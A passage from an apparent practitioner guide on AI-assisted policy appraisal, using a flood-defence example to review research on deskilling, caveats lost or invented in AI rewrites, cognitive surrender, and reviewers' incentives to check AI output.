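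Because Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, the assistant is a likely cause of the gap. However, the experiment covered a single session, and a quiz taken so soon afterwards cannot show how much either group would remember after a year of practice. The experiment also measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

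The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results.

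The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study was not randomized, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The review suggests that the patients may have been different, or that detection may vary with the season. Its search found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

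*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

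| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI system. After the system was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three less often.

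The result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall in the odds would take their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. By then, the inexperienced group had been in the study for an average of almost two years, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss.

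Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that could reconcile the two studies. In Poland, the doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the doctors in Norway no longer had the AI system. Doctors who are used to on-screen markers may search less actively on days without them, then recover once they stop using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI. If this explanation is right, the Polish result should be the greater concern for an office that keeps using AI, because its staff will not get the break that the Norwegian doctors had.

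Other studies have found no harm or even a benefit. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, and that the doctors who were already good at it improved faster. But over that time they could have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better on their own. The study compared only six doctors, using past records.

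### What this means for analysts

None of these studies measured economists, engineers or policy advisers, so the size of any effect on them is unknown. It could be larger or smaller than the effect on doctors. A doctor with an AI system still handles the camera, examines the bowel and decides what to remove. A professional who receives a finished appraisal may not have practised choosing a method, defining damage or looking for missing costs, so they could lose more skill than a doctor. But they have time to look things up, which a doctor in the middle of an examination does not.

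The studies give more reason for concern about beginners than about experts. Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiment found a large difference, whereas the evidence on experienced doctors is observational and mixed. An office may therefore notice no decline for years, until the senior analysts who can still find the errors retire.

An office can look for signs of this earlier by adapting the Polish comparison. It can ask its analysts to do a few appraisals without AI before it introduces a system, then a few more each year while the system is in regular use. A colleague who does not know which year each appraisal comes from can count the missing costs and unsupported assumptions. Junior analysts should do some of these appraisals too, since they have had the least practice working without AI.

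## Presenting the explanation to the decision-maker

The professional now has an assumptions log, a grid of specifications, a table of weights and a list of triggers. The councillors may have ten minutes for the whole item. They need to know what the professional recommends, what could reverse the recommendation and which judgements are theirs to make. These three points can fit on one page.

### A one-page statement

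The statement below applies the current 3% discount rate to all sixty years.

> **Flood protection for the town.** We recommend the wall, provided that engineers confirm its maintenance cost and the damage it prevents before you sign a contract. Over sixty years, after costs, the wall is worth £15.4m in today's money and the catchment scheme £9.9m. Our calculation includes no maintenance for the wall, which is almost certainly wrong, and the scheme is better if maintenance costs more than £197,000 a year. We assumed the wall prevents £2.0m of damage a year, but we cannot find a source for that figure. The scheme is better if the true figure is below £1.80m, and it would be about £1.80m if the wall failed in extreme floods. Maintenance of £100,000 a year combined with £100,000 less damage prevented each year would also make the scheme better. The wall costs £25m more at the start and protects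 the town, while the scheme protects poorer villages. We counted a pound of damage equally in both places, but it is for you to judge whether it matters more in the villages. If you think it matters at least 17% more there, the scheme is better. A new flood model could prove us wrong about the damage. We would also change our advice if a builder quoted more than £45.4m, or if engineers expected the defences to last fewer than 39 years. An AI system chose the two options, the sixty-year period and the damage figures. It gave no value to the scheme's ponds and woodland, or to effects on farms downstream. It also used an out-of-date Treasury rate for comparing future money with money today, which we corrected. We checked the arithmetic, but nobody has yet checked the damage figures.

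The page gives most space to two assumptions because the evidence for them is weak and a small error in either would change the advice. By contrast, engineers estimated the building cost, and it would have to rise about 14% above their estimate to change the advice.

The threshold for the villages is now 17%, up from the 9% calculated at the old discount rate. If the villages' median income is 10% below the national median, their Treasury weight of 1.15 is no longer quite enough to put the scheme ahead.

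The log, the grid and the calculations can go in an appendix. The ICO suggests layering information this way, with the most relevant first and the rest easy to reach, partly to avoid tiring people with too much detail. Its guidance concerns decisions about individuals, but councillors have the same problem with long papers.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can help people notice bad advice, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three sets of tasks, using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People working with the system did better than people or the system did alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit, but they made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

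Earlier experiments found that explanations improved decisions only when the AI system alone was more accurate than both people alone and the best combination of people and AI. In those experiments, people could have improved their results just by agreeing with the system more often.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a possible reason why explanations often fail to make people more careful. It applies the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain. People given an AI system's answer can accept it, check it or do the task themselves. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as the task gives them no new reason to check. If the explanation makes checking easier, they should rely on wrong answers less often.

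This favours giving switching values over a long account of the method. A councillor would have to learn some hydrology to check a description of a flood model, but can ask an engineer about the maintenance threshold. Neither paper tested switching values or decisions by councils, so this is only a reasonable guess.

The tone of an explanation matters too. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 and 2026 in which more confident AI output changed people's beliefs more. A confidently worded explanation could therefore persuade the council without helping anyone find the missing maintenance costs.

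### Explanations written for the wrong reader

Telling professionals to write clearly may not be enough. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 194 graduate students, most with some data science experience, who stood in for software developers. The students explained an AI device that examines images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Each student wrote one explanation of the device in general and one of a single result.

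In the first experiment, 124 students received a written policy on explanations. Some got one sentence and others a detailed list of requirements. The policy also gave one of two purposes (helping people work with AI or preserving their dignity) or none. Neither the length nor the purpose made much difference, and students often ignored what the policy required.

The other 70 students took part in the second experiment, where their grade depended on following the detailed policy. They met more of its requirements, but most of their explanations were no easier to understand. Across both experiments, Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations would make sense only to readers with expertise in machine learning. Many used terms such as "confusion matrix", and almost half of the explanations of a single result highlighted parts of an image with no indication of what the highlighting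 meant. The policy required an eighth-grade reading level, suitable for readers of about 13 or 14, but only four explanations of a single result met that requirement.

The one improvement from grading was that more students described how people would use the device and what could go wrong, particularly in the explanations for nurses. One of the better explanations for patients included the diagnosis, what it could lead to and an instruction to see a specialist urgently.

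The researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on patients or nurses. The students also had no access to medical staff, whereas an economist who has advised councils for years knows something about what councillors understand. But economists have their own jargon, equivalent to "confusion matrix". The one-page statement avoids the terms "net present value", "discount factor" and "switching value", although its conclusion depends on all three.

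The students were poor judges of their own work, and in the first experiment they often claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed. A professional who thinks a page is clear should therefore test it on another reader.

### Words, frequencies and ranges

Words such as "likely" and "possible" tell readers something about how sure the writer is, but readers interpret them differently. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare pairs of texts and decide which expressed greater certainty. Agreement among them was about 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A councillor who reads that the wall will "probably" hold may be more or less confident than the engineer who wrote it. The engineer can reduce this mismatch by adding a number, as in "probably (about 8 chances in 10)".

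AI systems also confuse neighbouring terms. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort 500 medical statements into five levels of certainty. It chose the right level 78% of the time. It did best with statements that a condition was absent and worst with those that called a condition possible.

A frequency can make a small probability easier to picture. The extreme flood in the example has a 1% chance of happening in any year, which sounds easy to ignore. If that chance stays the same and one year's flood doesn't affect the next year's chance, the probability of at least one such flood in sixty years is:

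1 − 0.99^60 = 45%

The professional could write, "Out of 100 towns with this risk, about 45 would have at least one extreme flood during the sixty years." This gives the risk over the whole appraisal period rather than for a single year.

A range is most useful when readers can compare it with the switching value. Suppose a new flood model estimates that the wall prevents between £1.7m and £2.3m of damage a year. The midpoint is still £2.0m, but the range includes values below the switching value of £1.80m, so the scheme might be better than the wall. If the range were £1.9m to £2.1m, uncertainty about the damage prevented would not by itself reverse the advice.

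The professional should also explain what a range covers. A range that contains nine out of ten of the model's results leaves out the most extreme tenth. If every run of the model assumes that the wall holds, even the full range leaves out the possibility that the wall fails.

AI systems are unreliable at conveying their own uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models' self-reported confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. In a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user's wording was anxious. A professional asking about a flood that could kill people should therefore request the probabilities explicitly. They should also leave the system's own confidence figure out of the explanation they give the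 decision-maker.

### How caveats disappear

Analysis usually goes through several drafts before it reaches a board or council. A commentary on Mondaq, a website for professional firms' articles, describes a typical sequence to lawyers, tax advisers and accountants. Someone drafts a technical note with AI, summarises it for colleagues, rewrites it for the client, revises it after comments and condenses it into a board paper. Even if the AI system does what the user asked at every stage, the final paper can lack the qualifications in the first note. The commentary offers no data, but several experiments have measured parts of this process.

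In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research tested what happens to real documents from 52 fields when 19 language models edit them over long jobs. For example, a model might have to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into the original. A perfect model would recover the ledger exactly, so any difference measured the damage.

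Laban and colleagues concluded that current models were "unreliable delegates". After 20 edits, the leading models they tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. About 80% of the damage came from occasional errors that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. The leading models still scored 94% to 97% after two edits, so someone who checked only the first redraft might find little wrong. These models' errors mostly changed content rather than deleting it, which made them harder to notice.

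Newer models released since then may do better. OpenAI's models had already improved from 15% to 72% on this test within 16 months. The test also covered all kinds of content, so its results do not show how often caveats disappear.

Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and to rewrite them for newspaper readers or patients. An AI judge, which they had compared with human readers, assessed whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. The paraphrases of scientific findings changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, and the newspaper versions in 44% to 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to increase certainty than to reduce it.

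Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases. With the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. The rates were much lower when models worked on whole documents, at 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in medical reports. Belem and colleagues checked the document results less thoroughly against human judgements.

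Du and colleagues found large losses when three models summarised 1,200 longer medical documents for clinicians or rewrote them for patients. With ordinary instructions, the new versions mentioned only 33% to 55% of the conditions and findings the researchers tracked. When a version did mention one, it kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and in about two cases out of five it made the statement definite. Multiplying the share mentioned by the share that kept their certainty shows that only 11% to 24% of the original statements survived with their certainty unchanged. Some of the omissions were probably reasonable, since a summary has to leave things out, but changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" is harder to defend.

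A summary can also apply a result too widely. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. They looked for three changes: dropping the limits on who or what a result applied to, turning a past result into a present fact, and turning a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. For a set of 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts.

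All these models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the Claude models did not overgeneralise significantly. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether they were true. An equivalent overgeneralisation in the flood appraisal would be to turn "the wall has the higher value on these assumptions" into "the council should build the wall".

Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad generalisation nearly doubled. When Du and colleagues told models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the best result rose to 63% of retained statements. Belem and colleagues reduced distortion in the newspaper task from 64% to 42% by combining a similar instruction with two others. Even with specific instructions, someone still needs to check the finished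 text.

### Caveats that have no source

Some recent models instead hedge too much. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. From GPT-5.5 onwards, OpenAI's models added clearly more unsupported qualifications than the original authors had used. GPT-6 Astra added the most. It weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 8%.

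The models had access only to the paragraph, so Liao and colleagues had two PhD students compare some of Astra's changes with the full papers. Most of the retractions were justified because the authors had overstated a claim or an explanation. Most of the added qualifications were not useful to a careful reader.

When asked only to polish the text, models used no more qualifications than the authors had. They used many more when asked for scientific accuracy, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. AI reviewers gave these last versions higher scores, but people in a small study found them harder to read.

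A professional who asks an AI system to prepare a paper for hostile questions may get caveats that have no basis in the analysis. These make the important caveats harder to find. If another AI system then reviews the paper, it may rate the paper higher for including the unfounded ones.

### Tracing each qualification

To catch both faults, the professional can number every qualification in the source analysis and look for each one in every later draft. They should compare each draft with the source, because comparing it only with the previous draft can miss a series of small changes. They then trace every caveat in the final paper back to its source.

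The table shows how this might work for an earlier draft of the flood paper. The wording is invented.

| Source analysis | Technical note | Summary | Council paper | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The wall's maintenance is missing | "Excludes maintenance of the wall" | "Excludes some running costs" | Nothing | Restore it, with the £197,000 threshold |
| 2. The £2.0m has no known source | "Provisional figure of £2.0m" | "An estimated £2.0m" | "The wall prevents £2.0m of damage" | Restore the doubt, with the £1.80m threshold |
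| 3. The wall may fail in extreme floods | "May not hold in extreme floods" | "Should hold in most floods" | "Will protect the town" | Restore the original meaning |
| 4. The damage stays the same every year | "Assumes constant damage" | Nothing | Nothing | Keep it in the appendix and record why |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | "Results may not apply to other towns" | Delete it; the council is deciding about one town |

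The second row shows why searching for missing sentences is not enough. Every draft contains the £2.0m, but "provisional" becomes "estimated" and then disappears. Du and colleagues found that their models' output scored around 82% on a standard measure of similarity to the original documents, despite the changes in certainty.

The professional can leave a qualification out of what the council receives if it couldn't plausibly change the decision, but should make that choice deliberately and record the reason. An AI system can help find the matching passages, but a person who knows the analysis should decide whether they still mean the same thing.

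### A test of understanding

Before the council votes, the professional can ask a councillor to put the page away and explain what would reverse the choice. A good answer would be "We should choose the scheme if the wall costs more than about £200,000 a year to maintain, if it prevents less than £1.8m of damage, or if we care enough about the villages." An answer like "The wall might turn out to be bad value" is too vague.

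Someone can repeat those figures without understanding them, so the professional should also ask the councillors about a new case. For example, what does the analysis favour if an engineer expects maintenance to cost £250,000 a year and nothing else changes? The correct answer is the scheme. If several councillors get this wrong, the professional should rewrite the page.

The professional should take a test too, by answering three questions without the AI system:

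- Where does the £2.0m come from? The AI system supplied it, and nobody has found a source. The council needs a flood model to confirm or replace it.
- Why does the advice change at £197,000 of maintenance? The wall is ahead by £5.4m, and at 3% each £1 a year for sixty years is worth £27.68 today. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about £197,000 a year.
- What if maintenance costs £120,000 and the wall prevents only £1.9m of damage? Together these reduce the wall's yearly benefit by £220,000. That is more than £197,000, so the scheme is better.

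A professional who cannot answer these questions is not ready to present the recommendation. A colleague should choose different questions for the actual test, because anyone can rehearse answers to three they have already seen.

Nahar and colleagues recommend that developers test their explanations on the intended readers. They point to medical schools, where students practise on people who play patients from a script. A colleague from another department could play the councillor a few days before the meeting, leaving time to rewrite the page.

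## Why reviewers stop checking machine output

The flood wall's missing maintenance cost was a single blank cell, which anyone checking the spreadsheet for missing costs would have found. But a reviewer who has approved thirty sound appraisals may not open the thirty-first. The reasons are partly psychological, but checking can also take more effort than it is worth to the reviewer, even when it is well worth the money to everyone else.

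### Right and wrong advice from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the problem.

Their three experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

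The first experiment involved 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot. The third experiment involved 450 people and also tested the effect of rewards and feedback.

| Share of questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

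The last two columns include questions on which participants never opened the chatbot, which was nearly half of them in the first experiment.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice.

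### What the 73% and 80% figures measure

News reports differ on how often participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives 73%, while The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives 80%. Both figures come from Shaw and Nave's paper and count only the questions on which a participant opened the chatbot and it was wrong.

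In the first experiment, participants followed the wrong advice in 79.8% of these cases. Across all the experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers, they followed it in 73.2%, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but answered wrongly in 7.1%. Shaw said "over 80%" in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, but in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), he gave the figure as about 80% and stated the conditions it applies to.

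The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did than either figure. In the first experiment, participants opened it on 53% of the questions for which it had wrong advice, so they followed that advice on only about 42% of all such questions. Some would have made the same mistake alone, because the wrong advice was the tempting answer, and people without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong.

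### Deadlines, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half had only 30 seconds per question. On questions without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the advice was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong, which may explain part of these drops.

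The time limit mainly affected what happened when people doubted the chatbot's advice. Across the three experiments, people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and found the right answer in only 6% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than usual. A reviewer with ten minutes may suspect that a damage figure is wrong but have no time to find a better one. The limit did not make people open the chatbot more often, and they followed wrong advice at about the same rate (72%, compared with 75% without a limit).

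In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy, from 64% without the chatbot to 46%.

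Warnings may be less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people rely on good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants became more confident after making poor choices.

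### Giving up "I don't know"

A reviewer who doesn't know whether an AI system's figure is right can say so and send the analysis back without having to produce a better figure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know.

The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In some groups, they earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

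| Share of questions participants declined to answer | No AI advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Participants in the first four studies had to ask for the advice. In Study 4 it appeared automatically, as it does when office software opens with a finished draft, and the effect was about as large.

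When no money was at stake, people with AI advice answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The people with advice must therefore have given up some answers they knew or could have worked out. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in Study 2, the only study that measured it.

Payments made people slightly more willing to admit ignorance. The Next Web reported a rise from 3% to 8%, but those figures come from different studies. Willingness rose from 2% to 8% in Study 3 and did not change significantly in Study 2. With money at stake, answering also lost people money on average. In Study 4, people who saw AI advice got 14% of the questions right and declined 7%, losing an average of about 6.5 cents per question. People without the advice lost less than one cent.

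Shaw and Nave combined payment with immediate feedback and saw a much larger change in behaviour. The feedback may explain the larger change, although the tasks and payments also differed. If so, this is discouraging for reviewers of long-term appraisals, because the council may not learn for decades whether the wall prevents £2.0m of damage a year.

### From puzzles to professional work

Evidence from people doing their own jobs is much less precise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no new data, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on people who supervise AI agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve. In one study they cite, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that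 code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts may be most likely to over-rely on AI just outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched an expert panel on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. The AI system alone did so in 14 cases. With the system's output, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. Cognitive surrender could explain the faster, slightly worse work, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of how to fit their model to data, not as a test.

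*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, suggests that the habit of not checking output can reinforce itself. Some students who had stopped evaluating the AI system's output relied on the system more when they got stuck. One said it changed so many things at once that it was hard to tell whether it was on the right track.

None of these works measured auditors, caseworkers or policy analysts, so the rates from the puzzle experiments should not be applied to them. Professionals know their subject and have reputations to protect, which should lead them to check more. But they may also check less, because checking an appraisal may take days, whereas a participant could check a puzzle in a minute. Both sets of experiments also used advice that was wrong far more often than advice from a system an office would keep using, and people have less reason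 to look for rare errors. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map of AI use".

The experiments also covered only one of the two errors that psychologists associate with automation bias. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as accepting the unsourced £2.0m, and an error of omission is overlooking a problem the system did not mention, such as the wall's maintenance. Every question in the puzzles asked participants directly for the answer that mattered, so the results cannot show how often reviewers make errors of omission.

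The direction of the effect is more likely to generalize than its size. People shown a fluent answer checked less and felt more confident in two quite different tasks, and the limited evidence from working professionals is consistent with that.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Even a reviewer with no psychological bias may decide not to check. Checking is worthwhile for them if:

their share of the loss × chance of an error × chance of catching it × size of the loss > cost of checking

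Suppose that 5% of an AI system's analyses contain a serious error, that each error costs £200,000 if nobody catches it, and that a check costs £900 of the reviewer's time and catches 60% of errors. The average saving from a check is:

0.05 × 0.60 × £200,000 = £6,000

The organisation and the people it serves therefore gain £5,100 from each check, after its cost. But if the reviewer bears only 10% of the loss, through their reputation, pay or career, the check is worth £600 to them and costs £900, so they skip it. They would need to bear at least 15% of the loss (£900 ÷ £6,000) for the check to be worth its cost to them.

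| Chance of an error | Average saving from a check | Share of the loss the reviewer must bear |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | £9,600 | 9.4% |
| 5% | £6,000 | 15% |
| 1% | £1,200 | 75% |
| 0.5% | £600 | No share is enough |

At an error rate of 1%, checking saves £300 more than it costs, but a reviewer would have to bear more than 75% of the loss to gain from checking, and hardly any do. Checking stops being worthwhile overall when the error rate falls below 0.75%. For a reviewer who bears 10% of the loss, it stops being worthwhile below 7.5%. Between those two rates, the reviewer has a good reason to skip a check that everyone else would want.

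The reviewer's share of the loss also depends on whether anyone would trace the error back to them. A reviewer who would bear 30% of the loss if identified, but has only a one-in-three chance of being identified, bears 10% on average. For a flood defence designed to last sixty years, the chance may be close to zero, because the reviewer will probably have retired by the time the error is found.

The chance of catching an error depends on the kind of check and the reviewer's skill. Checking the arithmetic in the flood appraisal could not have revealed that the £2.0m had no source. If reviewers lose practice and catch only 20% of errors, a check at a 5% error rate saves £2,000 and the required share rises to 45%.

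Reviewers decide whether to check based on the error rate they believe, which may differ from the true one. If the true rate is 5%, someone who bears 20% of the loss should check, since the check is worth £1,200 to them. If they believe the rate is 1%, they will value the check at £240 and skip it. This mistake is plausible because the experiments suggest that using AI makes people more confident even when the AI is often wrong.

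### How a better system can produce a worse result

Suppose the same system used to make serious errors in 8% of analyses. A reviewer bearing 10% of the loss would then have saved an average of £960 from each £900 check, and so would have checked. The check would have missed 40% of the errors, leaving an average loss of £6,400 per analysis, or £7,300 including the cost of checking.

An upgrade then reduces the error rate to 5%. The reviewer stops checking, and the average loss is 5% of £200,000, or £10,000. The system has improved, but each analysis now costs £2,700 more on average.

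Huang and colleagues show that this can happen in a more general model. A worker decides whether to do a task or delegate it to AI, and how much effort to put into checking the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The value of checking to the worker is:

chance of an AI error × chance of finding it × (worker's stake × chance of redoing the task correctly − cost of redoing it) − cost of checking

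The £900 example is a simpler version in which correcting an error is free and always works. If corrections worked only 75% of the time, the average saving at a 5% error rate would fall from £6,000 to £4,500, and the reviewer would need to bear 20% of the loss instead of 15%.

The employer in this model has more at stake than the worker and does not control how the worker does the task. Workers end up doing everything themselves, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking. The gain from delegating is the same for each task, so workers do best by delegating either all of them or none. A slightly better AI system can therefore make workers switch abruptly between the three behaviours. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grew faster as workers delegated more, the change became smoother, but workers still delegated too much.

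The employer benefits when workers are good at checking AI output and can lose when they are not. More capable AI increases the range of cases in which weak checkers do worse work than they did without it. A small improvement in a worker's ability to check can backfire if it persuades them to start delegating before they can catch enough errors. Overestimating the AI makes the problem worse, but it also occurs when everyone's beliefs are accurate.

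The model shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It also suggests that rewarding visible checking would help, though more for some workers than others, and that tight time limits lead people to check less.

### When accepting the output is reasonable

If an AI system is more accurate than the reviewer, accepting its output may be the best decision. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) makes this point about structured, well-defined tasks, and Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

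Their own results support this more than the headlines suggest. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot averaged about 51% correct, even though it was wrong about half the time, while people without it averaged 46%. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have helped them overall whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. For the participants with rewards and feedback, who did better on their own, that threshold would be about 53%.

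Participants also had no warning that the advice was so unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because it was nearly always wrong. But someone who believed that AI was right about three-quarters of the time, which would fit the average confidence of 76, could reasonably have answered instead of declining, even though they overestimated this system's accuracy.

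If a system is more accurate than the reviewer, that justifies using its answer instead of the reviewer's own, but it does not justify skipping the check. A system that is right 95% of the time may easily outperform the reviewer, yet in the £900 example a check is still worth £6,000. Accepting output unchecked makes sense only if someone has measured the error rate on similar work and a check would cost more than the losses it prevents.

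The flood appraisal does not meet these conditions. If the wall's maintenance costs £300,000 a year, choosing the wall leaves the council about £2.9m worse off than choosing the catchment scheme. A £900 check that catches 60% of such errors is worthwhile if at least about one appraisal in 1,900 contains one. Nobody has measured the AI system's error rate on flood appraisals, so nobody has shown that it is lower than that.

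### Accountability before the decision

Making reviewers answer for their work should increase the share of the loss they bear, and there is some evidence that it reduces errors. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people accountable for accuracy relied less on an automated aid and made fewer errors of commission.

The type of accountability matters. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants tend to agree with it. People who have already made a decision when they learn they must explain it tend to defend that decision.

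The recent chatbot experiments do not settle whether this works with modern AI, because they used small payments and nobody had to justify an answer to another person. Shaw and Nave list personal accountability among the influences still to be tested, and Marcoccia and colleagues say the effect of reputational stakes is unknown. Reviewers who must complete a checklist might complete it without finding more errors. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues' graded students followed the policy more closely, but their explanations were mostly no clearer.

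For the flood appraisal, this evidence favours telling the reviewer, before they open the file, that an engineer will ask how they checked the damage and maintenance figures. A reviewer who has to justify the check only to the council leader, who they know wants the wall, has less reason to look for the wall's missing costs. It would also help if the reviewer wrote down a rough estimate of each figure before opening the file. Shaw recommends forming an answer before consulting AI, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before making their own.

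## Where responsibility goes when output is accepted by default

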